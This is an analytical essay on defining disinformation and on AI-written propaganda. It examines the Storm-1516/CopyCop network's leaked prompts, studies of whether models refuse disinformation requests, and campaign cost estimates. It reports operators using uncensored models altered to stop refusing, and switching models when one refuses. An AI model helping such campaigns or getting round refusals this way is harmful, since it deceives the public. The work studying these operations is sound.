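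The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *What Is Disinformation?* (2015) that disinformation can be entirely true. In one of his examples, pursuers who did not recognise Saint Athanasius asked him where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away," which misled them about who was speaking. In another, a television commercial showed Black Flag insecticide outperforming a rival brand. The demonstration was real, but the advertiser did not tell viewers that the roaches had been bred to resist the rival's poison. Fallis also includes political spin, in which a politician emphasises only some of the facts.

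British law on foreign interference is similar. Under the *National Security Act 2023*, a misrepresentation can concern a person's identity or purpose, or the way someone presents information, "even if some or all of the information is true". A reasonable person must find it false or misleading, and whoever makes it must know or intend that it is. It is an offence only if there is a link to a foreign power and the person intends to interfere or is reckless about it. Without such a link, disinformation is not generally a crime, and even lying in elections is mostly lawful, according to the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2024).

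EUvsDisinfo, a database run by the EU's diplomatic service, covers messages that give a "partial, distorted, or false" picture of reality and spread pro-Kremlin themes. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, asked in a written question, *Definition of disinformation used by EUvsDisinfo*, why the service did not use the Commission's narrower definition. The database's criteria may suit a project that tracks Russian influence, but they can't serve as a general definition because they would exclude an equally partial article against the Kremlin.

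### Does anyone have to intend it?

Most definitions distinguish disinformation from honest mistakes by the intention to deceive or harm. Fallis considers this too narrow. Many people who spread conspiracy theories believe them, yet some websites and media outlets attract readers by promoting them, so it is no accident that people are misled. Fallis therefore defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading. Content has this function if its source intends to mislead people or systematically benefits when they are misled.

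The second possibility could cover much ordinary news. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, newspapers slant their reports to suit their readers. If a newspaper's omissions mislead readers and also keep them subscribing, the newspaper might be spreading disinformation even if its editors are sincere. Under the Commission's definition, too, economic gain can take the place of an intention to deceive.

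Language models make a publisher's intention harder to judge because they can distort quotations even when told not to, as Yoo and Shin's model did. A publisher who doesn't want such errors or benefit from them is spreading misinformation, not disinformation. If the publisher learns of the errors and doesn't correct them, the errors are no longer accidental by Fallis's standard.

Intention is also difficult to prove. Bleyer-Simon and Reviglio report that TrustLab, a company that assessed the EU's code of practice on disinformation, used the term "mis/disinformation" to avoid judging people's motives. Instructions given to a model can be unusually direct evidence of intent when they become public, as happened with Storm-1516's false French news sites.

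Specialists disagree about what misinformation means. *A survey of expert views on misinformation* covered 150 academics in the winter of 2022–23. About 40 percent chose a definition that limits misinformation to content spread unintentionally. The rest chose definitions that did not mention intention and so can include disinformation.

### Propaganda, hyperpartisan news and slopaganda

Propaganda can also work by drawing attention to selected truths, according to *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025), which defines propaganda as the intentional manipulation of beliefs for political ends. The paper gives the example of an outlet that reports crimes by white citizens as "crime" but crimes by Black citizens as "Black crime", and says Breitbart has done this. A left-leaning outlet would use the same technique if it mentioned a suspect's politics only when the suspect was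 conservative.

According to *Team QCRI-MIT at SemEval-2019 Task 4* (2019), the work of the French thinker Jacques Ellul supports the view that all biased messages are propagandistic, whether or not the bias is intentional. On that view, nearly every article in a partisan newspaper is propaganda, and the word no longer distinguishes manipulation from sincere advocacy.

Hyperpartisan news is extremely one-sided, but researchers disagree about whether falsehood is part of the definition. *Computational Assessment of Hyperpartisanship in News Titles* (2023) quotes one definition under which such articles look like regular news but ignore or fiercely attack opposing views. Another adds that they are "often riddled with untruths". *A systematic review of automated hyperpartisan news detection* (Maggini, Bassi and colleagues, 2025) covered 81 articles and found no clear definition in computer science.

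Some evidence supports treating one-sidedness and falsehood as separate properties. Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, analysed 1,627 articles that journalists had fact-checked. Of the 299 fake ones, 97 percent came from hyperpartisan publishers, so one-sidedness and falsehood often occur together. But writing style was a much better guide to whether an article was hyperpartisan or mainstream (an F1 score of 78 out of 100) than to whether it was fake (46). Left-wing and right-wing hyperpartisan articles also resembled each other in style more than either resembled the mainstream.

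The survey of academics found large differences between disciplines. Among psychologists, 72 percent counted propaganda as misinformation and 64 percent counted hyperpartisan headlines. The figures for political scientists were 36 and 23 percent. Whether the disinformation experts quoted in a news story condemn a partisan article could therefore depend heavily on their discipline.

Klincewicz and colleagues coined "slopaganda" for unwanted AI-generated content that someone spreads to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They argue that it differs from older propaganda in its scale, speed and ability to address each reader separately. As an example, they cite a Guardian report that News Corp Australia was producing 3,000 "local" AI-generated stories a week. That figure shows how much a publisher can produce, but it isn't evidence that the stories were meant to manipulate anyone. The word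 "unwanted" also makes the definition too narrow. Many readers want news that agrees with them, so a deceptive AI-generated partisan article might not count as slopaganda if its readers enjoy it.

### What a partisan article can deceive about

Much of the disagreement comes from treating an article as nothing more than its sentences. A generated partisan article can deceive readers about four things:

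- **The facts.** The article contains a false figure or an invented quotation.
- **The balance of facts.** Everything in it is true, but it omits the two-year funding limit so that readers will think the funding is permanent.
- **The author.** The byline belongs to a reporter who does not exist, as with the journalists invented by Iranian operators.
- **The outlet or sponsor.** The bus drivers' union, or a group that campaigns against taxes, secretly runs the "independent" paper that published it.

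Deception about the author or sponsor matters even when the facts are correct, because readers can't check most of what they read and have to rely on its source. Someone who knows that the union owns the paper has a reason to look elsewhere for the cost of the bill. A group that secretly owns several papers can also make its opinion look like a conclusion that many people reached independently. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) reports that people working against propaganda in Taiwan describe deception as one part of a broader effort to distort how common certain narratives seem.

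### Five hard cases

The table applies two of the definitions to five cases. It assumes that the articles could cause public harm, as the Commission's definition requires.

| Case | Deceives about | European Commission, 2018 | Fallis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly partisan newspaper that drafts with AI | Possibly the balance | Excluded | Only if its selection has the function of misleading |
| True article under an invented byline | Author | Unclear | Yes, if the byline is meant to mislead |
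| False local paper with only accurate stories | Outlet or sponsor | Unclear | Yes |
| Copy of a real outlet's site | Outlet | Yes, if the name counts as information | Yes |
| Labelled satire | Nothing | Excluded | No |

How to classify the unclear cases depends on whether a byline or a newspaper's name counts as part of the information. If it does, a true article by an invented reporter contains at least one false statement, and even Wardle and Derakhshan's definition could apply if the aim is to cause harm. If only the body of the article counts, a campaign that publishes only accurate articles falls outside that definition.

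Using a model does not make an openly conservative or progressive newspaper deceptive about its politics, but the newspaper may have to disclose the model. In the EU, publishers have had to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest since August 2, 2026, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The European Commission (2026) says the review must include fact-checking, not just a spelling check. It also expects the publisher to make the responsible party's identity and contact details easy to find.

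Giving a made-up reporter a photograph and a career history gives readers false reasons to trust the article. Pen names, which journalists used long before language models, are different because they can protect a real writer for whom an editor takes responsibility.

A partisan site can deceive readers by posing as a local paper, as some familiar American sites do. If a foreign power secretly runs such a paper in Britain, an offence under the National Security Act may apply. That offence does not apply if a British party runs the same paper with the same stories, although the deception about the sponsor is much the same. An AI label would not remove the deception, because it does not show who paid for the text.

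An operator who copies an existing news outlet's site borrows that outlet's reputation. Fallis mentions investors fooled by websites impersonating Bloomberg News. Even if a copied site prints only true stories, its readers are wrong about who selected them, and the trust it gains could later lead them to believe a false story.

Iran's state news agency once reported as fact a poll from the satirical newspaper The Onion in which rural white Americans preferred Iran's president to their own. The Onion's editors know that such mistakes happen but do not intend them, so Fallis does not count the stories as disinformation. A generated parody of Fox News or MSNBC should not count as disinformation either if readers can see that it is a parody. Someone who removes the parody label and passes the text off as real is spreading disinformation, even though the words have not changed.

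### Are outlet personas deceptive in themselves?

Someone who objects to all use of outlet personas could argue as follows:

1. An article written in the manner of a newspaper gives readers the impression that its journalists gathered the facts and judged which ones mattered.
2. If a model wrote it from an outlet profile, that impression is false.
3. The person who wrote the profile wanted to create the impression.
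4. Content that someone designs to create a false impression is disinformation.
5. Therefore, articles written from outlet profiles are disinformation, whatever their politics and however accurate they are.

The fourth premise is close to Fallis's definition, but the first three are not always true. Trhlik and Stenetorp generated their articles as research data, and nobody presented them to the public as journalism. A newspaper may also give a model its own editorial rules and the facts its reporters gathered, and have an editor check the result. Readers would then be right to think that the newspaper chose and approved those facts. Boxell and colleagues found that human journalists also adapt to an outlet's line.

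The opposing argument is that slant is old and legal, and that concealment is what makes it wrong. In *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) trace slanted reporting back to a monument from the 23rd century BC that praises an Akkadian king's victory, and date the ideal of objective journalism only to the 19th century. People can also use AI to persuade without concealing it. Daepp and colleagues found that creators in India often made their use of AI obvious, partly to reduce legal and reputational risks, and wanted to persuade people more than to deceive them.

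This argument is the better of the two, but it does not excuse everything a publisher does openly. An openly partisan paper can still print a false figure, or omit a fact in order to create a false belief. Klincewicz and colleagues' point about personalisation raises another difficulty. Every reader of a printed newspaper gets the same edition, so opponents can read it and reply. If a publisher sends each reader a different version, nobody outside the operation may know what it is telling people. That is also a kind of concealment, and an honest masthead would not prevent it.

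### A working definition

In judging generated news, disinformation is content that someone publishes to give readers a false belief about its facts, the balance of those facts, its author, or the outlet or sponsor behind it. The deception does not have to succeed. This definition leaves out public harm, which the EU definitions include. Bleyer-Simon and Reviglio explain that officials need the harm requirement to justify action against lawful speech, which is a separate question from whether an article is deceptive.

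Omitting a fact makes a true article disinformation only if the publisher means the omission to leave a particular false belief that the fact would have corrected. Without this limit, the definition would cover all advocacy. Outlet A's article is disinformation if its editors wanted readers to think that the funding was permanent. If they just believed that the benefits mattered more, the article is slanted, and critics can fault it for that, but it isn't disinformation. Outsiders often can't tell which it was. Invented biographies, copied logos and hidden owners are better evidence of intent to deceive, because they are harder to explain as editorial judgment.

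People who apply the definition also have to keep their own politics from biasing their judgment. In a 2018 survey that Menzner and Leidner cite, 41 percent of left-wing respondents thought the BBC had a right-wing bias, while 50 percent of right-wing respondents thought it had a left-wing bias. People can check their judgment of a case by reversing its politics and keeping everything else the same. For example, if a fake local paper secretly run by a union is disinformation, so is one secretly run by a group that campaigns against taxes.

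## Storm-1516: the instructions behind a network of false French news sites

Storm-1516 is a Russian influence operation, an organised effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Its operators use websites that pose as French news outlets, where language models write most of the articles. Researchers can usually only infer what the operators of such sites asked a model to do, but here they can read some of the instructions, which were accidentally published in the articles.

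### The operation and its sites

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, analysed 77 of Storm-1516's campaigns that ran from August 2023 to March 2025. Its parent body, the SGDSN, released the findings in a May 2025 report. Thirty-five of the campaigns were meant to discredit Ukraine, and the other 42 targeted the Russian opposition or Western governments and politicians, often around elections.

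Most campaigns start with a fabricated video or document. In 45 of the 77 campaigns, a throwaway social media account posted it first, often in the name of a supposed whistleblower. The operators then get foreign news sites to repeat the story, in most cases probably by paying them. The news site The South African admitted that an intermediary had paid it about €620 for an article claiming that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. Finally, pro-Russian accounts and other Russian networks spread the story further.

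CopyCop is the operation's network of news sites. VIGINUM estimated that it had more than 290 sites, filled mainly with press articles reworded by generative AI. Some of the sites use the names of former local newspapers. In at least 18 campaigns, a CopyCop site or account was the first to publish the false story, and in nearly all the other campaigns the sites repeated it.

The American security company Recorded Future treats Storm-1516 and CopyCop as two names for one network, but VIGINUM describes CopyCop as a separate network that Storm-1516 uses. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by Recorded Future's research division, Insikt Group, reports over 300 new sites between January and September 2025, at least 141 of which posed as French outlets.

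These sites carry relatively few of the operation's own fabrications, and people probably prepare most of those. The generated articles are far more numerous and serve mainly to make each site look like a working newspaper. Of 35 American sites that Insikt Group examined, only six had carried an original fabrication or come up on social media. The other 29 had so far only republished rewritten news. A generated article on a CopyCop site is therefore often a slanted version of a real story, and it misleads readers mainly about the outlet that published it.

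Both organisations link the sites to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Moscow. Recorded Future, citing the Washington Post and the US Treasury, reports that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, paid for the servers on which Dougan runs language models. VIGINUM was more cautious in 2025 and called the operation potentially coordinated by a Russian intelligence service. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) describes Storm-1516 as Russia's creation, without qualification. The EU sanctioned Dougan in December 2025 for running fake websites, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*.

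None of this has stopped the operation. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) covers 45 campaigns against Armenia since the spring of 2025. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) describes a recent fake BBC report about a stolen Cézanne.

### The first leaked instructions

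A prompt leak is part of a model's instructions that appears by accident in the published text. CopyCop's sites had leaks from the start. In Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), Insikt Group reports finding the same instruction in more than 90 articles on one site with a British name. The instruction was to rewrite an article from a conservative position, against the liberal policies of President Emmanuel Macron's government and in favour of working-class French people. The original articles came from two French outlets, La Croix and TV5Monde.

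Another page leaked a longer list of sympathies. The model was to be cynical about NATO and the American government, favourable to Donald Trump and Russia, and unfavourable to Joe Biden and large companies. Both leaks are short outlet profiles that do not name an outlet to imitate, and the sites themselves were invented.

The bylines were invented too. In June 2024, Recorded Future counted more than 1,000 different author profiles across the network.

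At that time, Insikt Group saw signs that the operators were using OpenAI's models. By 2025, it believed they had switched to uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models, running on their own servers. An uncensored model has been altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Dougan had complained in Moscow that Western models were too biased to promote Russian news. A French television interview also showed a script of Dougan's that calls Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

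The evidence for particular models is weaker. One leaked text gives January 2023 as the model's training cutoff. Insikt Group looked for an uncensored Llama model with a similar cutoff and named the two most popular candidates, Dolphin and Lexi. But the cutoffs models state are often wrong, and popularity is weak evidence of which model the operators chose.

### Comparing the false sites with the French press

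Icard, Vuichard and colleagues published the most detailed analysis of the French sites, *Propaganda Forensics*, in August 2026. They collected 2,646 articles from the year up to December 1, 2025, across 84 sites. The sites were already disappearing as investigators exposed them, so the collection includes only what was still online. The articles are short, averaging about 250 tokens.

For comparison, the team used 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from 12 sources. The articles came from the publisher of Ouest-France, a large regional daily that the operation has impersonated.

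The simplest measurement concerned quotations:

quotation score = (sentences containing a quotation) / (all sentences)

On average, 11% of sentences on the false sites contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the French press. A typical article on a false site has 14 sentences, one or two of them with a quotation. A typical press article has 18, about six of them with a quotation. The program counted anything in quotation marks, so it missed paraphrased sources and included words quoted ironically.

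Another program, VAGO, scored objectivity from lists of words:

objectivity = O / (O + S)

Here O counts names, dates and numbers, along with general or approximate words such as "some" and "about". S counts words of degree or judgment, such as "many" and "good", and first-person words such as "our". The false sites scored .55 overall, against .74 for the press, and scored lower on 19 of the 20 subjects that both collections covered. However, names and figures raise the score whether or not they are true, so a writer could improve an article's score by inventing statistics.

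The team divided each article into ten parts and had three language models rate the tone of each part. All three models rated the false sites as more negative, and a simple count of emotional words gave the same result. According to the model trained specifically for this task, the articles also became more negative towards the end. For example, one article about thefts of expensive bicycles accuses Macron's government of ignoring the thefts and so making a critical economic situation worse.

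Even after the team removed exact duplicates, nearly 10 percent of the articles on the false sites shared over half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5 percent in the press. This shows that the operators recycled text, but people can do that without a language model. In Johansen and Baumann's data, for example, many Danish outlets print nearly identical agency stories.

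### Three kinds of prompt leak

The leaks are much better evidence of machine writing. Icard and colleagues had a language model search every article for them, and it found at least one on 50 of the 84 sites. It gave each flagged article a single label:

| Kind of leak | Articles | What appeared in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the task | 115 | Notes on the source article or on how the model had followed its instructions |
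| Persona | 81 | Claims to be an expert, often with over 30 years of experience |
| English | 42 | English sentences or fragments in articles for French readers |

Together, the three kinds account for 9 percent of the articles. The persona leaks came mainly from one site, and most were in articles about data breaches and online scandals. The persona in them was an individual expert, not a news outlet.

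Some of the English leaks may have a cause other than a language model. For example, website software can add an invitation to subscribe to new posts by email. Nobody checked the leak detector against human judgments, so the team treats its counts as approximate. An article without a leak could also be machine-written, since a careful operator would have deleted the leaked text.

### The ten editorial rules

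The most informative leak is a checklist at the top of an article about Ghislaine Maxwell, the associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In it, the model describes how it carried out ten instructions, which makes the operator's demands clear but doesn't reveal their exact wording.

Some of the instructions were for ordinary rewriting. The model had to extract the article from its source, translate it into French, and reword it while keeping the substance and the people involved. It also had to leave out the names of other media, which would hide where the story came from. The political instructions were to condemn Macron, President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine and the Ukrainian military leadership, to speak well of Vladimir Putin, and to stress France's economic problems if the source mentioned them. The final rule was not to write about anyone who was not in the source.

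The instructions profile the outlet through editorial rules and don't use a general label such as "conservative". Such a profile can give dozens of invented newspapers the same politics without giving any of them a distinct voice.

The rules also conflict when the source does not mention Macron, because the model cannot both condemn him and leave out everyone who is not in the source. Another article contains a leaked comment that the original did not mention Macron, so the problem probably came up more than once.

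The Maxwell article shows how badly a model can follow such a profile. According to the checklist, the model added a direct condemnation of Macron and the French government, with the words "we firmly oppose" as proof. But in the article those words refer to conspiracy theories, and Macron is never mentioned. The article criticizes Zelensky only mildly, for statements that seem to contradict earlier promises. It praises Putin, as requested, for a "clear-sighted and objective vision", although its subject has nothing to do with Russia. It also repeats antisemitic insinuations while warning readers not to believe them.

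The model's size may be part of the reason. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that longer persona descriptions had little effect on small models, and the suspected Llama models have only about 8 billion parameters. Recorded Future says that uncensoring a model can make it worse at following instructions, which might also explain why so many leaks were published. Since the generated articles serve mainly to fill the sites, the operators may not have cared much about their quality.

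### Do the rules explain the measurements?

Icard and colleagues matched the rules to the differences they measured. They linked the ban on naming other media to the low quotation score, and the instructions to condemn people to the lower objectivity. They compared the rule about economic problems with the rising negativity, and the instructions to extract and reword articles with the repeated sentences. They did not test whether the articles were more favorable to Putin, or whether the model avoided adding people who were not in the source.

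The fit is looser than this list suggests. A model can leave out a newspaper's name and still quote the minister the newspaper interviewed. An instruction to change the wording should, if anything, lead to fewer repeated sentences. Negativity fits the instructions to condemn people better than it fits the rule about the economy, which applied only to some articles. The checklist article is also about the Epstein scandal, the only one of 20 subjects on which the false sites did not score lower for objectivity.

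It is also uncertain how widely these particular rules were used. The 115 articles with comments on the task suggest that the operators gave similar instructions many times, but only one complete list is known. Measuring how the articles portray Putin, Macron and Zelensky would be a better test, because ordinary rewriting should not lead a model to favour one over the others.

### Which model wrote the articles?

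To test Recorded Future's suspicion about Llama 3, the team used a method from Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024), in *Raidar*. When someone asks a language model to improve a text, it tends to change machine-written text less than human-written text, presumably because machine-written text already resembles what it would write itself. RAIDAR measures how much of the text survives:

similarity = 1 − lev(t₁, t₂) / max(|t₁|, |t₂|)

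Here t₁ is the original, t₂ is the rewrite, and |t| is the length of a text in characters. The Levenshtein distance, lev, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. Changing "bus" to "buses" takes two insertions, and the longer word has five letters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

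Icard and colleagues had seven models rewrite every article in both collections, using seven differently worded requests, and averaged the scores. They suspected three of the models (the standard Llama 3.1 8B and the uncensored Dolphin and Lexi) of writing the articles on the false sites, and included the other four for comparison. If one of the three had written those articles, it should change them less than it changed the articles from the French press.

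| Model | Role in the test | Articles it changed less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Suspect | False sites |
| Dolphin | Suspect, a version of Llama 3 | False sites |
| Lexi | Suspect, a version of Llama 3 | False sites |
| Mistral 7B | Comparison | False sites, by the widest margin |
| Zephyr 7B | Comparison, a version of Mistral | False sites |
| Qwen2 7B | Comparison | No significant difference |
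| Gemma 2 9B | Comparison | French press |

All three suspected models behaved as predicted, but so did the two Mistral models, which the team had not suspected. The team concludes that the result supports the involvement of Llama 3 and possibly Mistral.

Even that is generous, because the method was not designed to identify a text's author. Mao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to detect text by several other models, and they present this ability as an advantage. A model may therefore change an article very little just because the text is machine-written, whichever model wrote it. The method was also weakest on news, with an F1 score of 60 out of 100, compared with 95 on computer code.

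*A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewriting a text can identify the model that wrote it. The test used New York Times articles and versions of them by six models, and attributed each generated text to the model that changed it least when rewriting it. This was right 5 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing among six models. A result so far below chance may reflect a fault in the set-up, and it does not support the idea that models change their own text least.

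The two collections also differ in ways that could affect rewriting. *Learning to Rewrite* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the threshold between human and machine scores varied so much between kinds of text that one set for one kind often failed for another. A model may find little to change in a legal document, for instance, even when a person wrote it. A French press article full of quotations and a short, vague political article may likewise differ in how much a model changes them, whoever wrote them. That could explain why Gemma gave the opposite result.

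The difference between the collections was also small, accounting for about 2 percent of the variation in similarity between articles. With some 5,000 articles, the team could detect a difference that small in the averages, but it would be almost useless for judging a single article.

### Machine writing or propaganda?

The comparison has a more basic problem, which Icard and colleagues acknowledge. The articles on the false sites are machine-written propaganda from 84 invented outlets, while the articles they are compared with are human-written journalism from 12 established sources. Authorship, purpose and source all change together, so it is impossible to tell from the measurements which one caused a difference. The team argues that the leaked rules partly solve this, because some of the differences it found are required by the rules.

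Some of the gap in objectivity would probably appear in neutral machine-written news as well. VAGO's objectivity score depends heavily on names and numbers, and Johansen and Baumann's models lost names and numbers when they rewrote Danish news without any political instruction. The French sites' negative tone more likely comes from the operators' instructions or their choice of stories, because the Danish rewrites were more positive than the journalists' articles.

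Articles like these could be poorly sourced because a language model wrote them or because they are propaganda. GPT-4o hardly ever quoted anyone in Gude and colleagues' experiment, but Russian propaganda sites also cited few sources before ChatGPT existed. For *Exposing propaganda*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2024) collected 18,729 articles in nine languages from five pro-Russian sites launched since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Three of the sites started near the beginning of the war, so people probably wrote at least their early articles.

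Six annotators, including the designers of the study, read 95 French articles from these sites and from the national press, with the web addresses hidden. They judged the sourcing adequate in 35 percent of the propaganda articles and 80 percent of the press articles, according to Icard and colleagues. They also found the propaganda vaguer, more subjective and more exaggerated. The sites of 2025 fit almost the same description, so these traits alone do not show that a machine wrote an article.

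The earlier study, by Faye and colleagues, also raises doubts about VAGO's rating of the 2025 sites as vaguer than the press. In that study, VAGO's vagueness score had no significant correlation with the annotators' judgments of vagueness. The program mostly detects words such as "good" and "many", while the annotators looked for a lack of specific facts. VAGO's opinion score matched judgments of subjectivity better, with a correlation of 0.38.

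Researchers could separate the effects of machine writing from those of propaganda by having one known model rewrite the same French press articles twice, once neutrally and once under the ten rules. Differences between the originals and the neutral versions would come from the rewriting, and differences between the two rewrites would come from the rules.

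## Whether generated outlets make campaigns cheaper and larger

Storm-1516 fills hundreds of sites with rewritten news, and a common fear is that language models will let many other groups do the same. The first half of the argument is about production:

1. Language models will write slanted or false news articles for a campaign.
2. The articles are good enough for the campaign's purposes.
3. They cost much less than articles by human writers.
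4. The cost of writing is what kept campaigns small.
5. Therefore, language models make campaigns cheaper and larger.

The other half, that larger campaigns mislead more people, depends on who reads and believes the articles.

### Will models write the articles?

Models rarely refuse a campaign that only wants a slanted version of a true story. The nine models in *Left, Right, or Center?*, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, summarised news from a partisan perspective on request, though not always convincingly. Nothing in such a request shows whether the user is a propagandist, a columnist or a researcher.

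Requests for false stories are a harder test. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) gave 2,200 such requests to 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024. Some were for false claims about voting in Britain, such as that library cards count as voter ID, and others were for false claims about members of Parliament, such as an invented arrest for drug possession. The models had to write the opening of a news article, a profile for a fake social media account, a post about the news, or a reply agreeing with the post.

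Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro explicitly refused more than 10 percent of the requests in any part of the test. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some ordinary questions about elections, so the subject alone triggered some of their refusals. All three refused more often when the request described a right-wing persona than a left-wing one, and more often when the target was a Labour politician than a Conservative.

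The test provides less evidence about partisan newspapers than its size suggests. The news requests were for two sentences and specified no political leaning. Some of the requests were also fairly harmless, such as one in which a politician approved a nuclear power station. Williams and colleagues do not argue that models should have refused them all.

Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation, and Disinformation*, asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 for news articles promoting 324 false narratives, in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. Some requests named no audience. Others described a reader by country, generation and political orientation, in 150 combinations. The resulting dataset, AI-TRAITS, contains 1,596,672 texts. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced a fluent text with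 no refusal or warning:

| Model | No reader described | Reader described |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 89.6 | 93.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | 87.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.6 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.9 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.5 | 63.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4 | 53.3 |

The overall figure rose from 78 to 82 percent when the instruction described a reader, but the same instruction also asked for specific regional and cultural details, so the description may not account for the whole rise. The differences between models are much larger, so a campaign could have switched to another model if one refused.

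All these models are now old, and the evidence on their successors is less direct. In an audit of false claims about the 2026 Iran war, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that Mistral's chatbot Le Chat repeated state-sponsored falsehoods half the time. But repeating a false claim to a user who asks about it is different from writing propaganda on request, and a case from August 2026 is more relevant. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that operators in Russia had used ChatGPT to write German posts criticising Ukraine, the EU and the German government. The model evidently wrote them, and OpenAI stopped the operators by closing their accounts.

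A provider can close accounts because it sees how people use its service over time, but it can't see how they use open-weight models, which run without its checks. Recorded Future believes that Storm-1516 switched to such models. Refusals by commercial chatbots are therefore at most an inconvenience for a determined operator.

### Good enough for what?

Williams and colleagues also tested whether the texts passed as human-written. Between March and June 2024, 2,340 people in Britain each judged texts by one model mixed with an equal number by human writers. For nine of the 13 models, participants labelled the texts human more than half the time. The rate was 62 percent for Llama 3 and 59 percent for Gemini 1.0 Pro, both higher than the average for the human writers. However, those writers were other researchers with no reported experience of running propaganda campaigns, and the news results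 are based on openings of only two sentences.

The models were less convincing on local matters. In the two experiments about a politician, readers judged an average of 53 and 48 percent of the generated texts to be human-written. The figure fell to 44 percent when Londoners judged texts about a changed election date. According to Williams and colleagues, foreign campaigns have struggled with local detail in the past, so this weakness matters for anyone who wants to run a fake local paper.

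A campaign may also want different versions of a story for different readers. Automatic ratings in AI-TRAITS suggest that Grok-2 and GPT-4o tailored over 80 percent of their texts to the reader's country, generation and politics at once. But in a sample from all eight models, human raters found noticeable tailoring of any kind in only 120 of 270 usable texts, and they often disagreed. Personalisation that a program detects may be too faint or clumsy to matter much to a person.

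How good an article has to be depends on its purpose. Most of Storm-1516's generated articles are filler, which a visitor who came for one fabricated story may never open. The Maxwell article was poor journalism and poor propaganda, but it still filled a space on the page, and models have been good enough to do that for years.

### The cost of a thousand articles

Williams and colleagues compared the cost of writing articles for a hypothetical campaign that publishes ten a day for a month. A Chinese writing service charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, or about $4,500 for all 300. Gemini would have written the same amount for $0.30, and Llama 3 on a rented computer for $9.

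Those are 2024 prices for a simple request. A campaign that gave a model a full source article and a long outlet profile would pay more, because providers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes:

cost = N · (t(in) · p(in) + t(out) · p(out))

The cost of generating articles depends on their number, the tokens the model reads and writes for each one, and the prices per token read and written. Suppose the source and the profile come to 3,000 tokens and the finished article to 1,000, and the provider charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A thousand articles then cost $15 + $25 = $40. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user pays for that too. Adding 4,000 tokens of reasoning per article would bring the total to $140.

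A writer who earned $20 an hour and rewrote one article an hour would cost $20,000 for 1,000 articles. The wage and the prices are assumptions, but even if the model cost ten times as much, it would come to only 7 percent of the writer's pay.

Checking the articles affects the campaign's costs more than the choice of model does. If someone on the same wage spent five minutes reading each article, a thousand would take 83 hours and cost about $1,700, roughly twelve times the price of generating them. The campaign would then save around 90 percent instead of 99. The prompt leaks on Storm-1516's sites suggest that its operators often skip this check.

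### One site before and after AI

These estimates compare the cost of a model with that of a paid writer, but the operators of a fake newspaper may never have had paid writers. DC Weekly, a Russian-run site that posed as an American news outlet, used fictitious journalists and took nearly all its articles from elsewhere. Its leaked instructions closely resemble CopyCop's.

For *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected almost everything the site had published and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until September 20, the site copied articles word for word, mainly from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, at most replacing the source's name with its own. From that day on, a language model rewrote the copied articles. One of the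 first rewritten articles accidentally included a note that named OpenAI's GPT-3.

After the site began using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They could not rule out that something else, such as staff or budget, changed at the same time, and they had no similar site without AI for comparison.

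Cheaper writing probably does not explain the growth, because copying an article costs even less than having a model rewrite it. The published totals imply that DC Weekly was already putting out very roughly 70 articles a day by copying. It may have lacked suitable material, since a site that copies can only use articles that already have the slant its operators want. With a model, they could take a Fox News report and add hostility to Ukraine or NATO, or have a Russian state media report translated. The model also helped them choose source articles. Leaked notes show that it scored candidates for importance and gave 75 to a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the American tax agency.

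Wack and colleagues also report that the site covered a wider range of topics after the switch, but their main measure doesn't quite show this. They used a statistical model to estimate the mix of 28 topics in each article, then scored each mix with the Shannon index that Zamaraeva and colleagues applied to grammar. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55 percent, which they call almost double. The larger problem is that the index measures variety within each article rather than across the site. A newspaper with one article purely about crime and another purely about sport would score zero, while one that mixed crime and sport in every article would score higher without covering more topics. Longer or more rambling articles could also raise the average.

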